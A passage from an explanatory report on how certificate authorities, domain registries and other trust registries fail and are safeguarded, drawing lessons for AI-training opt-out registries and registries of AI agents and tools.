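A website could not have checked the scores by recalculating them, because the model and its data belonged to Cloudflare. A digital signature on the file would not have helped either, since the file really did come from Cloudflare. Centrally distributed judgments are therefore harder to check than keys or signatures, but a relying party can still notice implausible changes in them, such as the share of visitors classified as bots jumping to 100% in five minutes.

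Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the outage from outside, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence. Engineers initially, and wrongly, suspected an attack.

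Some customers avoided the errors by sending visitors directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes first saw this at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. X, the social network, switched at about 13:40 and became reachable again, although the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. According to Krebs on Security, other customers could not switch because they could not reach Cloudflare's control panel, or because they also depended on Cloudflare for the domain records they needed to change.

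Customers that bypassed Cloudflare also lost its filtering, so in effect they failed open. Aaron Turner of the advisory firm IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites did this over about eight hours, and that criminals could have seen in publicly visible domain records which sites had dropped their protection. One company he worked with logged a huge increase in traffic and could not yet tell how much was malicious. This is good reason to look for break-ins, but Turner named no site where one had happened.

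A second outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). InfoQ notes that both outages followed changes that went to the whole network almost instantly. The changes went out that fast because the people who run malicious bots also change their methods quickly.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work that it says would have prevented both outages. sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026) explains that settings changes now go out in stages, with health checks and automatic reversal. Cloudflare also prefers to "fail stale", keeping the last good copy instead of failing open or closed. Failing stale would probably have prevented most of the November outage, since engineers ended it by restoring an earlier version of the file.

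A permission registry could release updates in stages too. An hour's delay would matter little for a new training opt-out, but it could be dangerous when an operator is trying to withdraw a malicious tool.

### Removing Symantec

Cloudflare could fix its mistake by replacing a file. When the operator itself is the problem, relying parties have to stop trusting it. Browser makers did this to Symantec, which ran one of the largest certificate businesses and had taken over brands such as VeriSign.

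The case against Symantec began with a public post on 19 January 2017 about questionable certificates. In March, Sleevi and colleagues on Google's Chrome team wrote that the number of suspect certificates had grown from a reported 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four outside parties have certificates issued without properly supervising those parties, and had repeatedly delayed disclosing problems.

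Browsers could not have stopped trusting Symantec's certificates all at once without causing widespread disruption. These certificates had made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. In Firefox data, they accounted for 42% of certificate checks, although that figure gave extra weight to busy websites. The Chrome team also worried that seeing so many warnings would teach people to ignore them.

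Google proposed to reject Symantec's certificates gradually, starting with those that had the longest lifetimes. Website owners objected that the schedule was confusing, and one pointed out that someone with a single site would still see it stop working all at once. Another, who had already lost certificates when Google removed a different authority, accused Google of hurting innocent bystanders to punish a company. Others replied that nobody could rely on any certificate from an authority that had lost its credibility.

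The website owners had done nothing wrong, but continuing to trust Symantec would have exposed everyone to false certificates, including people who had never chosen Symantec.

The final plan was simpler. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives the main dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert, another authority, takes over issuing Symantec's certificates |
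| About 17 April 2018 | Chrome rejects those that Symantec issued before June 2016 |
| About 23 October 2018 | Chrome rejects all certificates from Symantec's old system, with a few exceptions |

Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it. Removing trust in Symantec's certificates took 21 months from the first public post, and Google said the final schedule was much later than the one it first proposed.

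Many websites still were not ready for browsers to stop trusting Symantec certificates. In February 2018, *Chrome 66 to Untrust Symantec-issued Certificates* (Bramus, 2018) relayed a count of about 100,000 affected sites among the million most popular, including icloud.com and tesla.com. By July the share had fallen from about 10% to 3.5%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. The Register (2018) reported that it was still above 1% in October, although DigiCert was offering free replacements.

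Mozilla postponed distrusting more Symantec TLS certificates in Firefox and accepted the added security risk. Some website owners seemed not to know about the deadline and others were waiting until the last moment, according to Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*. So even a small group of unprepared websites could delay the removal of an authority that browser makers no longer trusted.

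### Removing Entrust

Google used a less disruptive method when it stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, another certificate authority. It announced the decision on 27 June 2024 and applied it only to certificates issued after 11 November. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired, so website owners could change authorities at their next renewal.

Chrome enforced the cut-off using signed timestamps from transparency logs, which are public lists of issued certificates, so an authority could not easily avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate. Companies could choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own computers.

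The grounds were also different. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but mentions no attack using a false certificate. Entrust replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misread the industry's rules, and that its attempt to fix this had caused more errors that were "non-security related".

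Entrust's reply has some merit, since a formatting error does not let anyone impersonate a bank. But an authority that cannot follow routine rules or correct its mistakes may not handle a serious break-in well. Google's gradual method suited this complaint, but it would have been a bad response to DigiNotar, whose existing certificates included hundreds of fraudulent ones.

### Who could remove a registry written into law?

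Browser makers could remove Symantec and Entrust from their lists of trusted certificate authorities because they control those lists and because website owners could get certificates elsewhere. Neither condition would hold if a law required every AI developer to consult the same opt-out registry.

The EU has no such law, but a central registry at the EU Intellectual Property Office has support. Besides the Commission's feasibility study, the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin, has described a report that recommends building one at the Office. Suppose the EU made this registry compulsory and the records later proved badly unreliable.

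Developers would probably notice a registry's failure early, but they would be poor judges of whether to stop using it, because rejecting even a sound opt-out registry gives them more training material. A browser maker has little to gain from rejecting a sound certificate authority. Regulators would therefore have good reason to distrust a developer's complaints about a registry, even when they were justified.

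The Commission would be a more natural choice. According to SCL, it plans to publish a list of agreed opt-out methods and review it at least every two years. It could presumably drop a registry from that list, but the reviews could be two years apart, while Google gave Entrust's customers only four and a half months. The Commission would also be judging a system that it had promoted and that another EU body ran.

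The Commission's power to act alone is also disputed. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade group's policy site, argues that the Commission may help stakeholders agree on opt-out methods but may not impose them. If removing a method also required general agreement, owners who had registered thousands of works could delay it. Courts could settle a dispute about particular records, and the EU's legislature could repeal the requirement, but either would probably take years.

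Removing the registry would not cancel the refusals recorded in it. A certificate is useless once browsers reject its issuer, but the photographer Ines Varga has a legal right to refuse AI training on her work, wherever she validly expresses that refusal. The Code of Practice, as quoted in Open Future's response, says that its list of methods does not limit this right. A developer that stopped consulting the registry might therefore still have to respect the refusal she recorded there.

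Varga would also find it harder to switch registries than Symantec's customers found it to switch certificate providers. Their websites showed warnings until they replaced their certificates, but she would see no change in her pictures if developers stopped checking the registry. She might have to register them all again elsewhere, and some owners would never hear that they needed to do so.

The EU could follow Google's approach to Entrust by telling developers to ignore records made after a certain date while still respecting older ones. This would work if the registry's checks had only recently become lax and outsiders could confirm when each record was made. If nobody knew when the errors began, developers would need an older copy that somebody had reason to trust. A law making the registry compulsory would have to specify who may order such a suspension, on what evidence, and which copy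 developers should use in the meantime.

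## Safeguards, and what spreading authority changes

Permission registries can take most of their safeguards from web certificates and domain names, where attacks have already tested several of them. Some keep bad records out, while others only help people find them sooner or limit how long they last.

### Public logs

The certificate industry's main response to DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that show what each authority has issued. Suppose Larkfield, the invented ticket seller, needs a certificate for larkfield.example:

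1. The certificate authority sends a near-final version of the certificate to at least two logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. A browser that requires logging rejects any certificate without them.
5. Larkfield, or a monitoring service it hires, watches the logs for its own name and complains about any certificate it did not request.

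The log's software makes secret deletions detectable. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry, then a hash from each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash is left. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To prove that an entry is in a log of *N* entries, the operator needs to supply only about log₂*N* hashes, or 23 for a log as large as CommonsDB's 6.5 million declarations. Anyone who kept an old final hash can also check that the current log only adds to the old one. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so monitors need to compare the final hashes they receive.

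Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, points out that the industry's main rulebook has never required certificates to be logged. Browsers enforce logging instead. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy does not count an unlogged certificate as wrongly issued, but Chrome refuses to accept it. According to Ristic, a newer version of Chrome's separate policy for certificate authorities does require them to log near-final versions of certificates. Most software other than browsers ignores the logs, including the programs that servers use to exchange email.

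### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up domain names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a small Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Someone who held one of these certificates and could intercept a user's traffic could have posed as the service if the user's computer trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not.

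Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. The certificates support Fina's explanation, since one named a fictional company called "TEST D.D." and most of the other domain names on them did not exist.

Fina had put all 12 certificates in the public logs. It revoked five within 33 minutes of issuing them, but the other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days. The first public report appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued, when three were still valid.

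Cloudflare was better equipped to notice than most companies, because it operates logs itself and runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many certificates of its own to review every alert, so it had left alerts off for some of its domains. Even after the Hacker News post, its staff misjudged two direct reports, and the right team learned of the problem only on 3 September. The response was then fast. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

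Logging let anyone who looked reconstruct the whole history, but it did not ensure that anyone would look. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most programs that use its lookup service would also have accepted unlogged certificates.

Ristic describes a more harmful case. Someone, allegedly German law enforcement, obtained a certificate for the chat service jabber.ru and used it to intercept messages. That certificate was also in the logs, but nobody was watching them. Ristic's company sells monitoring, but both cases support his point that logs do little unless someone monitors them. He adds that logs may deter some attackers, who cannot know whether anyone is watching.

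Hiring a monitor does not fully solve the problem, because the monitor may also fail. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a system of receipts that would let a domain owner detect when a paid monitor has failed to raise an alarm, for example by testing the monitor at random or by using several monitors to check one another.

A transparency log would help protect an opt-out registry against poisoning, because even a change that an attacker reversed an hour later would stay in the log. It would help Ines Varga much less against Jonas Brandt, who registered her photograph under his own name. His claim doesn't mention her name, so she would have to search the log by fingerprint, and similar pictures by other people would cause false alarms. A company with paid security staff missed 12 certificates in its own name, so a registry should not rely on photographers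 to monitor a log. The registry could send alerts to registered owners by default, but it would have no one to alert about an unregistered work.

### DNS records that name the permitted authorities

By default, any certificate authority can issue a certificate for any domain. A domain's owner can limit this by publishing a DNS record, called a CAA record, that names the permitted authorities. All authorities have had to check for these records since 2017. If an authority finds none at www.larkfield.example, it checks larkfield.example and then .example.

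This safeguard protects Larkfield from mistakes at authorities it has never dealt with, but only if those authorities follow the rule. It would not have helped with 1.1.1.1, because CAA records cover domain names rather than IP addresses, and Fina skipped the checks it was supposed to make.

Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024), in *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*, compared the records with 4.6 million certificates issued over two weeks in June 2024. They found several ways for a restriction to fail:

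- Two domains had the tag "isssue" in place of "issue". Authorities ignore tags they do not recognise, so the misspelling removed the restriction entirely.
- 1,319 domain names had the same garbled value in their records, probably because owners had copied it from one another.
- The German bank DKB has its own authority, which DigiCert runs. The bank can permit it only by naming DigiCert, which also lets in DigiCert's other brands.
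- GoDaddy, another authority, confirmed a fault that had let it consider itself permitted when the record excluded it.

More than 777,000 names took their restriction from a separately administered part of the domain name system. In 108 cases, the record there also listed an email address for verifying control of the name. If a certificate authority accepted such addresses, whoever administered that part of the system could have obtained a certificate for a name they did not control.

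A tool registry could borrow the idea. Larkfield could name the registries that may list its tools, and agents could ignore listings anywhere else. Software should then treat an unreadable record as an error, not as permission for any registry to list the tools. Varga would gain less, because a record on her own domain would not cover who may register the copy of her picture on the travel blog.

### Control checks from several locations

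An attacker can pass a control check by diverting internet traffic. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and an attacker's network can falsely announce that it reaches Larkfield's. Part of the internet will then send Larkfield's traffic to the attacker. If the certificate authority is in that part, its check goes to the attacker's server, and the attacker passes.

In 2022, thieves used certificates obtained this way to steal about $1.9 million from users of KLAYswap and about $235,000 from users of Celer, both cryptocurrency services. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which refers to both incidents, requires authorities to repeat the check from distant locations, since a false announcement of this kind usually deceives only part of the internet. All 22 authorities and four browser makers that voted supported the ballot.

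The requirement has become stricter in stages. From 15 December 2026, authorities must use at least five remote locations, according to *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and if an authority uses five, only one may disagree with the main check. Those that agree must span at least two of the world regions used to allocate internet addresses.

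Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, tested the method by diverting traffic for addresses they controlled. They made almost 1,500 test attacks between pairs of data centres and recorded which side each of 106 possible checking locations reached. For a victim at location *v*, they defined resilience as:

*R*(*v*) = 1 − *S*/*A*

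*A* is the number of attacking locations, and *S* is the number of those locations from which an attacker could obtain a false certificate. The score for a set of checking locations is the median across all victims, so some victims have less protection than the score indicates.

The best sets stopped more than 87% of the attacks. An earlier study by Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, had put resilience at 97% with only two extra locations, and above 99% if every location had to agree. The 87% figure deserves more weight for live systems because it comes from real traffic, while the earlier study used simulated routes, which often differ from real ones. The 87% figure still isn't definitive, because one hosting company supplied all the attacking and victim locations.

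Checking domain control from several locations does not help when all of them see the same false information. Networks prefer routes to narrower blocks of addresses, so an attacker can divert traffic everywhere by announcing a narrower block. A thief with the password to Larkfield's domain account can change the real DNS record. Registries of agents and tools that rely on control checks should still run them from several locations. An opt-out registry gains little from doing so, because control of a domain does not show who took a picture.

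### Records that expire

Short lifetimes limit the damage from bad certificates that nobody has noticed, even when browsers fail to check for revocation. In April 2025, the certificate industry voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

Each of Fina's certificates was valid for a year. With a 47-day limit, the one that lasted 102 days would have expired on 10 July 2025. The other two that were valid when the story was published would still have been valid. A shorter lifetime would therefore have reduced the exposure but not ended it.

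Short-lived certificates make websites and agents depend more on the authority that issues them. A website with a 47-day certificate needs about eight a year, and every renewal can fail. NANDA's certificates for agents often last less than five minutes, so a ten-minute outage at the issuer could leave honest agents without valid certificates.

Expiry suits records that grant something, such as a tool's place on an approved list or a licence to train on a picture, because a publisher that has lost control of its domain would fail the next check. But in an opt-out registry, a missing record may count as permission. If Varga's refusal lapsed because she missed a renewal message, expiry would have created a false permission. Refusals should therefore stay in force until their owners withdraw them. Expiry also does not stop Brandt, who can keep renewing his false claim.

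### Locks on existing records

Two kinds of lock can protect a domain name. With a registrar lock, the company that sold the name refuses to transfer it until the customer turns the lock off, usually through the online account they use to manage the name. A thief with the customer's password may be able to turn it off too. With a registry lock, the organization that runs the domain ending, such as .com, refuses changes until an authorised person confirms them separately, for example by phone.

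Additional locks appear to have worked in the New York Times case, where Melbourne IT said that locked names on the compromised account were unaffected. They would not necessarily stop an attacker inside the registry, as in the Sea Turtle attack on Greece's .gr. They also slow legitimate changes, which is a serious drawback when a website has to move to a new server during an outage.

An opt-out registry could reduce that drawback by delaying only the changes that loosen a restriction. It could act at once when Varga changes "allowed" to "not allowed", but message her and wait a week if a request arrives to reverse her refusal. A tool registry could similarly delay new versions, which might have given people time to notice the altered extensions in the GlassWorm attack. It would need a fast route for urgent security fixes.

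A lock protects whatever record is already there. If Brandt registers Varga's picture first and locks his record, it will protect him from her.

### Making false claims expensive

The penalties for false takedown notices under American law deter few people, because claimants are hard to catch and the law excuses honest mistakes. A small charge that applies automatically can work better. Domain registrars could once return new names within five days for a full refund. Speculators registered millions of names, kept those that earned advertising income and returned the rest. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, began charging registrars that returned too many names, and in August 2009 it reported that returns had fallen by 99.7% in under a year.

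The charge worked because each name was worth very little. A registry could apply the same idea by taking a deposit with each declaration and keeping it if the declaration proves false. If a false claim earns *g* when it succeeds and the registry catches a share *d* of such claims, the deposit has to exceed:

*g*(1 − *d*)/*d*

If the registry catches one false claim in ten, the deposit must be more than nine times the gain. For a claim worth 20 cents, that is $1.80. MediaMuv's fraud took an average of about $470 per song, which would have required a deposit of about $4,230 each. No honest musician could pay that for a whole catalogue. Even at $1.80, Varga would have to leave $540 with the registry to protect 300 pictures.

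Better detection would do more to deter false claims than a larger deposit. If the registry caught half of all false claims, the deposit would only have to exceed the gain from a false claim. A registry could also let everyone make a few hundred declarations without a deposit and require one only for bulk claims. It would then need identity checks to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts.

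Appeals can correct mistakes that deposits fail to prevent, but only if the injured person learns of the mistake, can prove it and has someone to rule on it. While an appeal is pending, an opt-out registry should treat the work as refused, because a false refusal is easier to undo than a false permission. This rule lets false claimants block works they do not own, so repeated baseless objections should carry a penalty.

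### Is centralization the problem?

Outages and break-ins lead some people to argue that centralization is the problem, and that the solution is to distribute the registry. The argument depends on four premises:

- Registries fail because one organization controls them.
- If many organizations share control, a failure at one of them does little harm.
- A distributed registry does not need a central authority.
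- If nobody can alter a record, relying parties can trust it.

Control by one organization explains some of the worst failures. One bad file from Cloudflare disrupted websites around the world, and one break-in at DigiNotar exposed people who had never heard of the company. Centralized control does not explain false ownership claims, however. MediaMuv deceived an intermediary as well as YouTube, so a second organization in the chain did not help. Distribution also made the ClawHub repair harder, because copies of malicious skills survived after the registry had deleted them.

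A better argument for CommonsDB's planned federation is that museums and archives know their own collections. Splitting the work among them could improve the records and reduce dependence on one operator. But unless the central view distinguishes between the registries, Brandt could use the one with the weakest checks.

### One hundred authorities, or two that must agree

Whether distribution makes a system safer depends on how many organizations an attacker has to defeat. If any of *n* authorities can vouch for any name, and each has an independent chance *c* of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one fails is:

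1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

With an invented yearly chance of 0.2%, the result rises quickly:

| Authorities that can vouch for any name | Chance that at least one fails in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 300 | 45% |

The web certificate system spreads authority across many organizations, and Birge-Lee and colleagues count several hundred certificate authorities. Having so many makes it easy to replace a bad one but gives attackers more targets.

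If two particular authorities must both agree, the chance that both fail is *c*², or 4 in a million. But if any two of the 100 are enough, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 1.7%, more than eight times the risk with a single authority.

The figure of 4 in a million also holds only if the two authorities share no weak check. If half of each one's risk, or 0.1% a year, comes from a shared weakness, such as the same software, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 1,000, or 250 times as high. The outdated .mobi contact server is one such weakness, since two authorities that consulted it would both have received the same wrong answer.

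Requiring both registries to agree also reduces availability somewhat, because a lookup fails if either one is offline. For an opt-out registry, this requirement would add little protection if each accepted the claimant's word, because Brandt could register Varga's picture in both.

### Where the central authority goes

Distributed designs usually keep a central authority somewhere. In the Agent Root proposal, one root still decides which registries may enrol agents. Zhang and colleagues add the registry's name to the agent's name, so an agent from abc.com might become abc.com.atiagent.cn. A relying party can then see who enrolled the agent and reject a careless registry. But whoever controls the root could drop an honest registry or keep a bad one.

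The proposal's stronger checks also depend on the same registry, which confirms control of the domain, publishes the DNS records for the combined name and hosts the agent's description. Someone who broke into the registry might be able to change all of these together. A transparency log run by a separate organization would be more useful than another proof from the same registry.

Singh and colleagues describe the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which names each record by a hash of its contents so that a recipient can verify a copy from any server. The service uses a signing system called Sigstore to show who produced a record. They acknowledge the criticism that this still leaves the root of trust partly centralized, and suggest also recording the signatures on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold and extend under common rules. This would show that a signature existed at a certain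 time, but not that the signer was honest.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) restricts authority instead of combining it. Each domain can vouch only for its own agents, using signed statements that expire, and one domain's trust in another does not pass to a third. An attacker who broke into another company therefore could not create a false Larkfield agent, so this design avoids the 18% problem. It still depends on the domain name system, which has its own root. A relying party also has to decide which domains to search and trust, and Larkfield's signed statement about its own agent would not reveal that it sells passport numbers. Rodriguez tested how well the names describe existing tools and how lookups perform, but these tests provide little evidence about resistance to attack.

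Importable Web Bot Auth lists come closest to having no centre, although most website owners will probably keep their provider's default.

### Why a ledger keeps false claims too

DECORAIT, a 2023 prototype by Kar Balan, John Collomosse and colleagues, lets creators record whether developers may train on their pictures, and is also meant to help creators get paid. It combines a distributed ledger with visual fingerprints, grouping similar fingerprints into clusters for search and storing only part of the data on the ledger.

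A ledger of this kind prevents any single operator from deleting a refusal Varga has registered or backdating a different one. But the software checks only that an entry follows the ledger's rules, for example that its signature is valid, and Brandt's false claim can follow them too. If he registers her picture before she does, the ledger will permanently and correctly show that he was first, which may look like evidence of ownership.

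Nobody can erase an entry, so correcting the record requires adding a second one. Somebody then needs the authority to tell developers which entry to follow. If a court or an arbitration panel decides, the system has a central authority again, at least for disputes. If the ledger's participants vote, they will know no more about who took the photograph than YouTube knew about who owned the songs MediaMuv claimed.

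A ledger can also make an owner's mistakes permanent. If Varga loses her secret key and the system has no recovery procedure, she can no longer change her own record. If there is a recovery procedure, the people who run it can be deceived, as Network Solutions was over sex.com.

For most registries, a transparency log offers much of the same protection as a distributed ledger and is simpler. One operator can correct records quickly, and outsiders can see every correction. A ledger is worth its extra complexity mainly when participants fear that the operator will refuse to publish their records.

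### What a relying party can do itself

Developers and agents' owners can take precautions before registries improve. The most useful is to treat a registry's answer as one piece of evidence, and to require more evidence when a mistake would be serious or impossible to undo.

Suppose 0.5% of a registry's permissions are false, and each false one costs a developer $1,000 in compensation and legal work. That averages $5 per permission. A second check that costs $2 per permission and catches 90% of the false ones would save an average of $4.50, so it is worth making. If each false permission cost the developer only $100, the check would save 45 cents, and the developer would have no financial reason to make it. Varga's own loss counts in this calculation only if the law makes the developer pay for it.

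The second check has to use information independent of the first. Asking another registry that copied the same record adds nothing, but messaging the photographer at an address on her own website might expose Brandt.

An agent's owner can require stricter checks for riskier actions. The agent might need only a registry entry to read Larkfield's timetable. It could be allowed to buy a ticket only through the exact tool name and version its owner approved, and only within a spending limit. A person might have to confirm before it sends a passport number. Ordinary software should enforce these limits. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) argues that written instructions to a model are not enough for security and that agents need outside validation.

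Relying parties should also keep dated copies of the answers they receive. If Varga complains in 2028 about a model trained in 2026, a copy could show whether the registry listed her refusal at the time. The copy is much better evidence if the registry signed and dated it. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues note that certificate authorities save the DNS records they consulted, but that those records usually carry no signature or period of validity, so they cannot prove or disprove an authority's account of a wrongly issued certificate.

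Storage is not a serious obstacle. Five billion answers of 500 bytes each would take up 2.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A developer that works from a local copy of the registry could store even less by saving only the signed copy it used for each dataset.

### Signatures that can be replaced

Logs, ledgers, agent cards and dated copies all depend on digital signatures, and a registry must be able to replace its signature method. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 December, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards.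 Both said they will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

The statement does not mention registries or specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, so a registry's operator cannot tell from it whether old records are at risk. The operator should prepare as if they might be. If an attacker could forge signatures, a false permission in Varga's name would pass the same test as a real one.

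Replacing the signing method for new records is fairly simple if each record identifies the method it uses and the software accepts more than one. The software must eventually stop accepting the old method, or an attacker will keep using it. Old records are harder to update because some claimants will have died, closed their businesses or lost their keys, and cannot sign again.

A transparency log partly solves this problem. The operator can sign the log's final hash with a new method, and that one signature covers every existing entry. It would show that those entries were there before anyone could forge the old signatures, as long as the operator signs in time and the hashes remain secure. It would not correct claims that were already false when the operator signed.

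### Safeguards against the four failures

| Safeguard | Impersonated claimants | False ownership declarations | Registry poisoning | Single points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | Exposes them if the real claimant is watching | Exposes them if the owner searches by content | Exposes altered records | Does not prevent outages |
| Naming permitted registries | Leaves fewer registries to deceive | No help | Leaves fewer registries to attack | Can increase dependence on the named ones |
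| Checks from several locations | Stop many diversions of traffic | No help | No help against stolen passwords | Can tolerate the loss of a location |
| Expiry | Limits how long the record lasts | No help if the claimant renews | Catches some addresses that changed hands | Makes outages more harmful |
| Locks | Protect existing records only | Can protect a false record | Stop many unauthorised changes | Slow down urgent repairs |
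| Deposits and penalties | Deter cheap bulk claims | Deter cheap bulk claims | Deter mass submissions | No help |
| Appeals | Correct them after a complaint | Work if somebody can decide ownership | Correct individual records | No help |
| Two registries that must agree | Require two deceptions | Little help if both accept the claimant's word | Require two break-ins, unless they share a weakness | Leave more lookups unanswered |
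| Distributed ledger | No help | Preserves them | Prevents quiet changes to old entries | Survives the loss of one operator |
| Dated copies of answers | Help to prove what happened | Help to prove what happened | Reveal later changes | Provide older answers during an outage |
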